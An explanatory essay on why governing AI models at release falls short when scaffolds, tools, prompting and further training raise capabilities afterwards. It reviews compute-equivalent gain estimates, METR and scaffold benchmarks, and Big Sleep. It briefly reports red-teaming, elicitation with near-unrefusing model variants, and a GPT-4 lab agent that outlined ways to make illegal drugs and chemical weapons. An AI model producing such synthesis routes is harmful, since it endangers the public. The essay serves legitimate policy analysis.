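# Governing AI models as fixed artifacts when capabilities grow after release

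## Testing and licensing a model at release

Companies and governments try to control the risks of advanced AI largely by examining each new model before its release. The developer tests one version, publishes some of the results, and uses them to decide whether to release it and with what safeguards. Some legislators have also wanted to require a government licence. All of this applies to a release snapshot, the version and settings that the developer tests and describes at release. But people have repeatedly made released models more capable by connecting them to tools, letting them compute for longer, or training them a little further. A test result can therefore go out of date even if the released model stays the same.

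### Models and the systems around them

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. First, a program has the network predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a stretch of text, compares the prediction with the actual token, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Developers then train the network further to follow instructions and decline some requests. The result is a file of numbers that developers can use to serve millions of users without changing it.

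The model file does nothing until somebody loads it onto computers, writes the standing instructions that precede every conversation, chooses how much computation the model may spend on an answer, and decides whether its output can trigger a web search or run a program. A scaffold is software around the model that plans steps, calls tools, keeps memory and feeds results back to it. When a scaffold lets a model act over many steps toward a goal, the model is called an agent. The trained network without these additions is the base model, and systems as different as a chatbot and a coding agent can be built on the same one. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) compared a model to a carpenter whose abilities vary with the tools available. They wrote that better tools can improve the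 combination of model and tools "even if the underlying model is largely unchanged".

### What testers do before release

In a dangerous-capability test, testers try to make a model do something they do not want it to be able to do, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues described the techniques as qualitative and bespoke, but the practice has since become more regular. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes several kinds of test for misuse. Question sets are the cheapest, because a computer can run and mark them at scale. LAB-Bench has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on tasks like interpreting figures and manipulating DNA sequences, and the VCT has 322 scenarios, written by PhD-level virologists, on practical knowledge of virology laboratory work. In expert red-teaming, specialists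 play the adversary and look for weaknesses by hand. Human uplift trials measure how well people do with the model's help, which is closer to what a regulator wants to know, and developers increasingly cite them when deciding on deployment. But the same paper calls the field methodologically immature, partly because developers often do not make clear how they ran their tests.

The results of these tests depend on the conditions testers choose. A model that fails a task when given only a bare question may succeed with a better prompt or a search engine, so testers try to bring out its full capability, a process called elicitation. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), calls for the highest capability settings, a variant of the model that almost never refuses, and "the best presently-available scaffolds". The result therefore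 depends on when the test is run, which the developer acknowledges by treating any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

A newer method tests how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) takes the openings of real conversations from earlier products, with identifying details removed, has the new model write the next response, and audits the results. A developer can then state an expected rate of misbehaviour before release and compare it with the rate users encounter afterwards. Few other pre-release tests can be checked in this way. However, because the conversations come from earlier products, the sample will miss uses that nobody had yet tried.

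The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds a gap between how models perform in tests before deployment and how they perform in real use. It describes error-prone models that scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones, which implies that some harms surface only in use. Poor tests cause some of this gap, and better ones would narrow it. The rest arises because the conditions of use change after testing, so more careful testing at release would not remove it.

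### Why one test seemed enough

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) write in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, that testing at release assumes a model's capability profile is primarily a function of the compute and data used to train it. If so, the profile is settled by the time training ends, and a test at that point describes the model users will receive. They use the term "model-level governance" for measures that depend on such a profile, like dangerous-capability tests, security for the weights, and safeguards trained into the model. The term excludes export controls on chips because they apply regardless of what any given model can do.

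Testing a model at release rested on the assumption that prompts and tools made only a small difference compared with the step from one generation of models to the next. For some years this was a fair description. Researchers had found scaling laws, under which a model's error on its training task falls predictably as compute, data and the number of weights grow. Specific abilities were harder to predict. Anderljung and colleagues noted that modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi had seemed to appear suddenly in larger models, though other researchers disputed that reading of the data. Such surprises, if real, gave regulators a further reason to test each new model when its training ended.

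Cost was another reason to regulate models at release. The 2023 paper estimated that the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create. Only a few companies could afford that, so a regulator that checked those companies' models at release could hope to see every model that mattered. Release was also the last point at which a developer that shared its model's weights had full control over them. In February 2023 Meta allowed researchers to apply for the weights of its LLaMA model. Within a week users had posted them on several websites, against the terms of the licence.

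But the same paper pointed out that using a trained model is vastly cheaper than training one. Far more people can therefore experiment on a finished model than could have built it, and some will find methods that its makers missed. This barely weakened the assumption while scaffolds were crude. Goemans and colleagues argue that since late 2024, much more of the progress has come from non-model gains, their term for improvements that do not come from a better base model. Developers have also learned to train models that make good use of extra computation when answering.

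Goemans and colleagues consider a serious objection, that the base model still limits what a scaffold can achieve. Google's Big Sleep, which joined a language model to a code browser and a debugger and found a previously unknown software flaw, was built on a model at or near the frontier, as were other well-known agent systems. Goemans and colleagues accept this but reply that as widely available models improve, more people can reach a dangerous result, even if the best results still need the best models. I think the objection is a good reason to keep testing base models at release, but it doesn't justify treating their capabilities as fixed, because knowing that scaffolding can't make a weak model strong doesn't tell us how much it can improve a strong one.

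### What stays fixed

The idea that a released model is fixed combines three claims: that its weights do not change, that its capabilities do not change, and that the risk it poses does not change.

A model's weights are stored in a file, and anyone who holds two copies can compare them to see whether the weights have changed. A downloaded model's weights stay the same until somebody trains it further, and the weights of a model on a company's own servers stay the same until the company updates it.

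Testers measure a model's performance under the methods they know, and those methods improve. Users found, for example, that asking a language model to reason step by step made it markedly better at some problems. One could instead define capability as the best performance that any prompt, tool or scaffold will ever draw from the weights. Capability in that sense would never change, but no tester could measure it.

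The risk a model poses depends on outside conditions as well as on its capabilities. Anderljung and colleagues would count a capability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly raises the risk of harm above what it would be without the model. By that standard, risk can fall without any change in the model's capabilities, for instance if companies that synthesise DNA start screening orders for dangerous sequences, and it can rise if a defence lapses.

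A 2023 experiment shows that additions outside a model's weights can give a system new capabilities. Researchers connected a language model to the internet, let it run code, gave it documentation for laboratory hardware, and put it in remote control of an automated laboratory. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, identified the model as GPT-4 and noted that the resulting system could design, plan and execute complex experiments. The model could not have run an experiment through a chat window alone. Anderljung and colleagues report that in some cases the system would outline and carry out viable methods for making illegal drugs and chemical weapons.

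### Licences and commitments in 2023

The idea of licensing AI models reached a wide public on 16 May 2023, when a US Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Senator Lindsey Graham drew a comparison with nuclear power plants, which nobody may build without a licence. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Altman asked for an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could "take that license away". He also wanted independent audits and "specific tests that a model has to pass before it can be deployed", and said the scheme was meant for more powerful future models. The power to withdraw a licence would let the agency respond to changes after approval, but Altman did not name anything that would prompt it to re-examine a model, and without doing so it would have little ground for withdrawing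 a licence.

Marcus went further, asking for a safety review before widespread deployment, like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives to medicines, and for an agency that would monitor AI, "not just prereview but also post", and could recall products. Marcus's example was Auto-GPT, open-source software that an outsider built a few weeks after OpenAI introduced plugins for ChatGPT. It let an AI system access the internet and source code. Marcus wanted an external agency to seek reassurance about cybersecurity before such a product was released. Licensing OpenAI's model would not, on its own, have put any duty on the person who wrote Auto-GPT. Montgomery opposed a new agency and preferred to regulate particular uses of AI, but also spoke of monitoring a model's behaviour continuously over its life cycle.

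*Frontier AI Regulation* followed in July and gave the fullest treatment of what should happen after approval. Anderljung and colleagues discussed a deployment licence that would be "granted and sustained" as long as the developer met a set of safety standards, though they thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities. Their proposed standards also covered released models. Developers would repeat a lightweight risk assessment regularly, for example every three months, to account for new enhancement techniques, and again before any large update. They would change the safeguards if the risk category changed, and remain able to withdraw the model at short notice. Together, these proposals come close to making reassessment a condition of keeping the licence.

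The paper also proposed accounting for later gains in the first decision. A model would avoid extra restrictions only if severe harm was very unlikely "even assuming substantial post-deployment enhancements". If testers found no severe risk but were unsure about such enhancements, the developer would limit who could receive the weights and watch for new techniques. After a period without clear evidence of severe risk (the paper's example is twelve months), the model could move into the safer category. The paper gives no reason why techniques found after a year would matter less than earlier ones. The plan also depends on the developer keeping control of the model because, as the authors acknowledge, new safeguards may be impossible once a model has spread.

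Seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in the same month, and these were much closer to a one-time check. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) committed them to a red-teaming regime "for all major public releases of new models within scope". Testers were to pay attention to "the effects of system interaction and tool use", so the drafters knew that what a model was connected to mattered. The companies also accepted that systems "may continue to have weaknesses and vulnerabilities even after robust red-teaming", and promised bounties or similar rewards for outsiders who reported them. But the text doesn't require companies to test a released model again. It covers only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, which excludes an old model with a new scaffold, however capable the combination.

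Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later scored the sixteen companies that eventually signed, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke the commitments into 30 indicators, each a verbatim excerpt, and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 54%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Because the scores relied on public disclosures, a low score may reflect secrecy as much as inaction. None of the indicators concerns retesting after release, so a company could have scored 100% without ever retesting a model. The White House had reworded the scope in September 2023 to cover models more powerful than the signatory's own best, but testing was still triggered by a new model.

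That September the senators who had led the May hearing, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a framework for legislation. In the version from Senator Blumenthal's office, companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models would register with an independent oversight body. Their licences would depend on maintaining programmes for risk management, "pre-deployment testing", data governance and "adverse incident reporting". Incident reports would cover problems after release, but only once something had gone wrong, and the framework did not require anyone to retest a model when a new tool or technique appeared. Another Senate proposal, which Senator Reed's office announced in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, would have had safeguards "reevaluated on a recurring basis". This would keep the rules current but would not in itself check whether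 an already approved model could now do more.

By May 2025 the industry had become less enthusiastic about licensing. Altman told senators that month that regulation should be sensible and should not "slow us down", which Fortune (2025) contrasted with his testimony two years earlier. Hawley and Blumenthal continued to pursue it. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would bar the deployment of an advanced model until it met safety criteria under a programme run by the Department of Energy. Daniel Ho of Stanford University has cautioned that testing before deployment is important "but it is not enough", and has urged lawmakers to add reporting of adverse events. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*,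 the bill only partly met this concern, through annual updates from the department to Congress.

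## Measuring capability added after training

A developer that wants to account for later improvement when it releases a model needs to estimate how large that improvement will be. Scores on benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions or tasks, are a poor basis for this estimate because a ten-point gain on a maths test may reflect a very different amount of progress from a ten-point gain on a general-knowledge test. Researchers have tried to make gains comparable by converting each one into the amount of extra training computation that would have raised the score as much.

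### Compute-equivalent gain

Suppose a developer trains a model with compute C and then applies a post-training enhancement, such as tool use, prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning (a short round of further training on selected examples). The developer then estimates C', the training compute needed to match the enhanced model's score without the enhancement. The compute-equivalent gain is C'/C. A gain of 5 means the enhancement raised the score as much as five times the training compute would have, and a gain of 1 means it made no difference.

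Estimating C' requires knowing how scores rise with training compute. The simplest assumption is that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Suppose each tenfold increase adds 15 points and an enhancement adds 12. Multiplying the compute by C'/C would add 15 × log10(C'/C) points. Setting this equal to 12 gives a gain, C'/C, of 10^(12/15), or about 6.3.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that each tenfold increase in training compute adds 15 points. If each tenfold increase added only 6 points, the same 12-point improvement would count as a gain of 100, and if it added 30 points, as a gain of about 2.5. A high figure can therefore mean that an enhancement is powerful, or that more training does little for scores on that test.

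### The 2023 survey

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) used this measure in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* to compare enhancements that other researchers had tested on different benchmarks, and sorted the enhancements into five types. Tool enhancements teach a model to use tools such as a web browser. Prompting enhancements change the text the model receives. Scaffolding enhancements organise its work into steps or divide it among several copies of the model. Solution-choice enhancements use a program to pick one of many answers the model produces. Data enhancements supply better examples for fine-tuning. The table gives one example of each type, with the paper's estimates.

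| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Compute per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Fine-tuning GPT-3 to use a web browser | Over 13 on a question-answering test | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | About 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
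| Solution choice | A second model rates 100 answers and submits the best | Over 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | About 200 times |
| Data | Fine-tuning a model on its own checked solutions to coding puzzles | Over 22 on a coding test | About 0.04% | Unchanged |

Most of the figures are lower bounds because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and instead searched published papers for cases where a small model with an enhancement beat a larger one without it. For instance, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, outscored the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on tests of facts, maths and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. Toolformer showed no significant improvement on translation, even though it had access to a translation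 system.

Most of the enhancements had gains equivalent to more than 5 times the training compute on at least some tests. Epoch AI, a research institute that took part in the study, published a summary under the same title that described the gains as equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute, for less than 1% of the cost. That cost covers only the computation for fine-tuning. One method for checking mathematical reasoning used about 0.001% of the original training compute, but it also required people to label 800,000 reasoning steps, which would take more than a thousand hours at five seconds each.

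These figures are now mainly of historical interest. They come from models like GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, and Goemans and colleagues note that standard tool use and prompting methods have since become ubiquitous. The developer of a current model will often have tested it with these methods before anyone else adds them.

The estimates also had flaws, most of which made them too high. The figure for step-by-step reasoning came from comparing PaLM models of different sizes, and the largest was trained on too little text for its size. This made extra training compute look less useful than it was, which inflated the estimated gain. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer models, the gains were smaller. Researchers also tend to publish results on the tests where their method does best.

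Some of the estimates used very little data. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts, GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5, and Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 had taken ten times as much compute to train. LATS, an agent design, scored 39 points higher than an earlier one, so they estimated that its improvement was equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of 10^(39/15), or about 400. This extends a line through two data points to more than twice the distance between them, and they called the result very uncertain. For one combination of fine-tuning and majority voting on a maths test, the same method gave a factor of 1.2 million. They took such implausibly high results as a sign that the straight-line assumption had failed.

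C' is undefined for many agents, because a scaffold can let a model run code or control laboratory equipment, and no amount of extra training would let the bare model do either. Davidson and colleagues therefore gave no estimate for several of the scaffolds they reviewed, and suggested comparing agents with one another instead.

### METR's experiment

In March 2024 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published an experiment that measured gains from post-training changes without converting them into compute. It ran a series of increasingly elaborate agents, built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, on the same 195 tasks. The tasks fell into 12 families, which included repairing a faulty server, building a simple web service, answering difficult science questions with a browser, and estimating unfamiliar quantities without a browser. METR had not used any of these tasks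 to develop its agents. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, by which point success rates had levelled off.

The researchers first kept the scaffold simple, with only two tools for running commands and code, and changed the version of GPT-4 inside it. The agent succeeded on 5% of the tasks with the raw network, which OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions, and on 30% with the June 2023 version. They then kept the June version and improved the scaffold, adding tools for editing files, browsing and handling images. In the final scaffold, the model proposed eight actions at each step, and a second model, fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them. The success rate rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

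OpenAI's further training helped about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable after competently fine-tuning it to act as an agent. Two publicly available scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest agent with the same model.

For a rule about released models, the 8 points matter more than the 25, because users ordinarily had no access to the raw network and OpenAI had done at least part of the further training before the first release in March 2023. The 25 points matter mainly to testers, who will badly underestimate a model if they examine it before its developer has finished training it.

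But the 8 points may understate what outsiders can add. METR could use only OpenAI's fine-tuning service, without full access to the weights, and it did not try several obvious techniques. Its tasks were also not chosen to represent dangerous capabilities, where OpenAI may have left more room for easy improvement. Other choices probably inflated the measured differences. METR spent only a day or two getting the raw network to act as an agent, and for some task families it kept only the kinds of task that a GPT-4 Turbo agent could sometimes do. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) later found larger effects from scaffolding alone, with a single model's scores differing by up to 28 points on a test for general assistants.

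### Reasoning models

The best-known later estimate of a compute-equivalent gain concerns reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1, in 2024. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated how much more compute OpenAI would have needed for GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, to match o1's scores without this training.

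Epoch AI's researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the compute and scores of OpenAI's earlier models, because scores level off as they approach the maximum. They used the curve to estimate the compute that would match o1's score, then divided it by the compute used for GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level multiple-choice science questions, this ratio, or gain, was about 9. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, estimates of the gain ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of around 10. The additional training probably used less than 20% of the original compute.

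With extended thinking switched on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 10 to 20 times as many tokens, and Epoch AI attributed roughly half of the improvement to these longer answers and half to the training. Epoch AI also partly guessed which models to compare, since neither company had said exactly which model it started from. About 10% of the benchmarks it examined showed essentially no improvement, including one that involves guessing where a photograph was taken.

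Both companies sold their reasoning models as new products, so a rule requiring tests of each new release would have covered them. The estimate still matters for older models, because anyone who holds a model's weights can in principle train it further. Judging by o1, a model finished before 2024 may have had much more room for improvement than its developer knew at release.

### How gains vary and combine

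A gain measured on one model may not carry over to another. Davidson and colleagues found that larger models often benefit more. Step-by-step prompting helped them more than it helped small models, and small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools at all. Very small models still have this problem. In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, Wang and Huang (2026) ran models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion weights in five scaffolds, and 127 of the 357 usable runs left none of the files the task required.

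The strongest models don't necessarily gain the most. A model that already does a task well without help has less to gain from help, and a test on which it scores near 100% can't show much improvement. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. On the harder tasks, the most capable Anthropic model depended on them most, but OpenAI's and Google's models didn't follow this pattern.

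*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) addresses the same difficulty for changes to training itself, by treating the gain as a function of compute. It compares the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one, so no single number describes its gain.

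Multiplying the gains from separate enhancements can overstate their combined effect. Two enhancements each worth a factor of 10 are worth 100 together only if their effects don't overlap. If both help a model catch its own arithmetic mistakes, the second has fewer left to catch. Davidson and colleagues suspected that combined gains were smaller than the product but had too little data to check. Gundlach and colleagues tested this, again for changes to training, by removing the changes from a small model one at a time and then together. The product of the separate gains was 21.7, while the measured gain from the whole set was 7.9.

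### Forecasting later gains

A regulator deciding about a model today would most like to know how much it will improve as people apply new techniques over the next few years. Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate this in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, written in March 2024 for SaferAI, an AI risk assessment organisation. They focused mainly on models whose weights are public or stolen, because people can keep enhancing them indefinitely. They distinguished these gains from the overall trend in AI performance, which also reflects new models.

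They began with the estimates from the 2023 survey and reduced them to what they guessed each technique would contribute to an average task. For example, they reduced a gain of about 20 that applied mainly to answering questions to 8. To combine techniques, they raised the smaller gain to a power between 0 and 1, which they called "composability", before multiplying. They estimated a gain of 9 from the tools available by the end of 2021 and a gain of 7 from Toolformer. Since Toolformer overlapped with the earlier tools, they gave it a composability of 0.3. The combined gain was 9 × 7^0.3, or about 16, whereas simple multiplication would have given 63.

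Using a similar rule to combine the five types, the researchers estimated that total gains had grown about tenfold a year. This estimate depended largely on their guesses about composability. Values they thought defensible gave growth of between about 4 and 40 times a year (0.6 to 1.6 powers of ten). Over two years, that becomes 16 to 1,600 times, which is too wide a range to base a rule on. They asked readers not to take the central figure too seriously. On HotpotQA, adding ReAct to LATS multiplied the gains almost exactly, which suggests higher composability than they had assumed.

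There must also be a limit to what enhancements can do for one model. Lifland and colleagues thought, for example, that nobody could enhance GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, enough to match GPT-4 at competitive programming. A steady tenfold gain each year would imply that somebody eventually could. They recommended that researchers forecast performance directly instead of using compute-equivalent gain, and run experiments on the tests that matter for dangerous capabilities.

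Pimpale and colleagues forecast performance directly in 2025. According to Starace, they made separate forecasts for agents with low and high elicitation. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair, the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 33% with low elicitation and 62.2% with high. A forecast of what the best agents will be able to do is useful for planning, but it combines the effects of better models and better scaffolds. A developer cannot tell from it alone how much of the progress will reach a model it has already released.

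### Inference, systems and asset gains

In a 2026 position paper, Goemans and colleagues classify capability gains after training by what somebody adds to the model. Inference gain comes from more computation at the time of use. Systems gain comes from scaffolds, tools, elaborate prompts and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer and testers don't have. One system can draw on several of these. For instance, an agent that searches for software flaws may need a scaffold to examine the code and a lot of computation to test possible attacks.

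The 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues counted training a model to follow instructions as an enhancement, but the classification by Goemans and colleagues excludes this kind of standard post-training because developers routinely do it before release. Most of the improvement that METR measured between versions of GPT-4 would therefore count only under the older definition, so figures based on the two definitions aren't directly comparable.

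Asset gain is the hardest of the three to measure. The assets could be classified data on pathogens, undisclosed software vulnerabilities, government expertise in nuclear physics, or a closed network on which a state practises cyberattacks. Their owners have good reasons not to share them, so developers can't include them in tests, and outsiders can't tell how much they would add to a model's capabilities. Few people hold such assets, which limits the risk somewhat. Developers could test models with national security agencies, but Goemans and colleagues expect results from one restricted asset to be hard to generalise to another.

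They suggest that asset gains could be large, citing the 2023 survey for the claim that specialised data can be worth a thousandfold increase in training compute. The evidence for this is thin. The survey estimates a gain of 1,700 for fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers, but that figure applies to a single maths benchmark and comes from the same table as the implausible 1.2 million. The same fine-tuning gave a gain of about 5 on two of the other three benchmarks in that table, and none of these results involved secret data.

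Goemans and colleagues add three sources of gain that may matter more later. The first is embodiment, in which a model controls a robot or other physical equipment. The second is continual learning, in which a model's weights change as it works, so the model in use would gradually become different from the one tested. Today's language models mostly don't do this, partly because learning new tasks tends to make them worse at old ones. The third is diffusion, the combined effects of very many AI systems in use at once, such as trading agents that trigger one another's sales in a falling market. Tests of a single model would miss these effects, and a compute-equivalent gain would have no clear meaning for them.

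Goemans and colleagues want researchers to track the difference in capability between base models and their enhanced versions and to forecast how it will grow. They think this is most promising for inference gains, where performance has begun to follow regular trends as computation increases. Systems gains are less predictable, though experiments can measure the effect of particular enhancements. They consider even the current effect of restricted assets and diffusion hard to measure.

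## Tools and agent scaffolds

Tools and scaffolds account for much of what Goemans and colleagues call systems gain. A model only produces text, so other software has to carry out any action the text specifies. Anyone with access to a released model can write that software without changing the weights.

### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a program that calculates the wrong delivery dates in leap years. The scaffold builds a prompt from its standing instructions, the user's request and a list of tools, such as tools for reading files, editing files or running commands. The model replies with text in an agreed format that names a tool and what to use it on, perhaps the file that handles dates. The scaffold checks that its rules allow this, reads the file and adds the contents to the conversation. Then it sends the whole conversation back to the model, which proposes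 the next action, such as changing one line.

The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the scaffold has to resend what the model needs from earlier calls. It can resend everything on a short task, but on a long one the conversation outgrows what the model can read at once, so the scaffold has to shorten it. It may save a long output to a file and keep only a preview, or ask the model to summarise the earlier steps.

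Eventually the model outputs a message claiming that the program is fixed. A simple scaffold stops there, but a more thorough one first runs the program's tests. If the leap-year test still fails, the scaffold adds the error message to the conversation and the loop continues. If every test passes, it accepts the work. If there are no tests, the scaffold can prompt the same model or another one to judge the result. The scaffold also ends the run after a set number of steps or tokens.

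Checking that a run produced the required files matters most for weak models. Many runs in Wang and Huang's study produced none of them. A scaffold that relies on the model's claim to have finished will count a run as complete even if those files are missing.

In the leap-year example, the model supplies knowledge of calendars, the corrected line and the choice of what to try next. The scaffold supplies access to the files, a record of earlier attempts and the chance to retry after a failure. The test results matter a great deal because they give the model information it could not have produced by reasoning longer.

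A scaffold can also do more than give a model access to tools. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) examines scaffolds that call a model repeatedly and use earlier answers to choose later questions, for example by going back to an earlier point when an attempt fails. It shows that a model able to carry out each step of such a procedure may still be unable to represent the whole procedure. Training a model of the same size to imitate the combined system may therefore fail. If so, testers cannot always learn what a model and scaffold can do together by testing the model alone, however well they prompt it.

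### Changing the scaffold and keeping the model

Starace ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, whose questions require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. In the ReAct scaffold, the model takes an action, sees the result and chooses the next action. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, the same model plays three roles: it drafts a plan, carries it out with tools, and then accepts the answer or sends it back. In the planner-executor scaffold, the model writes a complete plan without using tools and then follows it from a fresh prompt. Each model attempted 53 easier and 86 harder questions three times each in every scaffold. Starace published the hypotheses before collecting data. The table shows the percentage of correct attempts at the harder questions.

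| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56 | 84 | 82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 74 | 71 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 | 51 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69 | 75 | 86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76 | 78 | 82 |

The 28-point difference mentioned earlier was for Opus. It leaves out runs that a software fault ended early. The fault affected only Anthropic's models, mainly in the two scaffolds with a planning stage. Counting those runs as failures reduces the difference to 14 points.

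The ReAct scaffold also had different tools from the other two, with a full web browser instead of a search tool and no text editor. The 28 points therefore reflect both the tools and the design of the loop. The other two scaffolds had identical tools, and Opus scored almost the same in both. The scores of Haiku, the weakest model, differed the most between those two, by 26 points. Gemini's differed by 11, and the remaining two models' by less than five. Starace had also switched off the models' extended reasoning to save money, so the planning stages may have replaced some of the reasoning the models would otherwise have done themselves.

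The choice of scaffold made an even larger difference on CORE-Bench v1.1, a set of 39 tasks in which an agent must get a published paper's code to run and report a result from it. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.4 completed 94.9% of the tasks in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, but only 51.3% in CORE-Agent, an open-source scaffold. With 39 tasks, a gap of a few points means little, but 44 points is far too large to be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.6, however, completed every task in CORE-Agent and only 92.3% in Anthropic's own Claude Code, so CORE-Agent was not simply a bad scaffold.

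The logs of these runs help explain the gap. In CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 read its answer off an image of a chart in 56% of runs, compared with 1% in Codex CLI. It often did so after giving up on the paper's code, and agents that fell back on charts were right only about half the time. Across all models and scaffolds, repairing the original code succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for rewriting it.

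Two scaffolds can also produce the same score when the model solves different tasks in each. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. For both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, every task was solved in at least one scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports a similar pattern across several benchmarks and estimates an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varies more with the scaffold than with the model. It recommends testing a model in several scaffolds if the aim is to learn about the model itself. Differences on individual tasks matter for dangerous-capability tests, where success at one task can be more important than the average score.

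In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added parts of a scaffold one at a time to mini-SWE-agent, a very simple coding scaffold, to see which ones helped. They used ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which an agent must recreate a whole program from scratch. With the model Qwen3.7-Max, dedicated tools for handling files raised the score by 4.6 points. Helper agents with specific jobs, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's, raised it by 5.9. General-purpose helpers lowered the score. Compressing the agent's memory lowered it by 4.9 points, probably because the summaries left out details the agent needed later. All the parts together raised the score from 42.9 to 50.3, close to the 52.3 that Claude Code reached with the same model.

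In Hu and colleagues' examples, the fuller scaffold helped mainly by directing the agent's effort. When the agent had to recreate jq, a tool for processing data files, it ran the original program 133 times in the simple scaffold to see how it behaved, and its copy passed 25% of the tests. In the fuller scaffold, it ran the original 43 times, and its copy passed 68%. On another program, the agent in the simple scaffold looked at the original only three times before it started writing. The fuller scaffold increased this to 45, and the share of tests passed rose from 62% to 75%.

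### Big Sleep and its successors

Big Sleep, the agent mentioned earlier that combined a model with a code browser and a debugger, is an early example of a scaffolded model doing something new outside a benchmark. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for unknown software flaws, built it with Google DeepMind using Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had already released. The researchers showed the agent a recent change to SQLite, a widely used database program, and asked it to look for related problems. The agent identified a possible fault and tried to test it. A component it needed was missing, so it found another way to run the test and eventually confirmed a real flaw.

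Google Project Zero (2024) described an AI agent that found a flaw in SQLite. It believed this was the first public example of an agent finding an unknown, exploitable flaw of its kind in widely used software. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw in October 2024, on the day they received the report and before it had reached an official release. Project Zero called the results highly experimental, and its researchers had made the task easier by telling the agent where to start. They thought a conventional testing program written specially for SQLite would probably do at least as well, although a standard one they tried had failed to find the flaw in 150 hours of processor time.

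In July 2025, Google said Big Sleep had helped identify another SQLite flaw, previously known only to attackers, in time to stop them from using it. Google Cloud described this as probably the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a flaw. That October, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a second agent, CodeMender, which repairs flaws as well as finding them. It had already contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects. Google has since begun offering it to customers as a managed service, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*.

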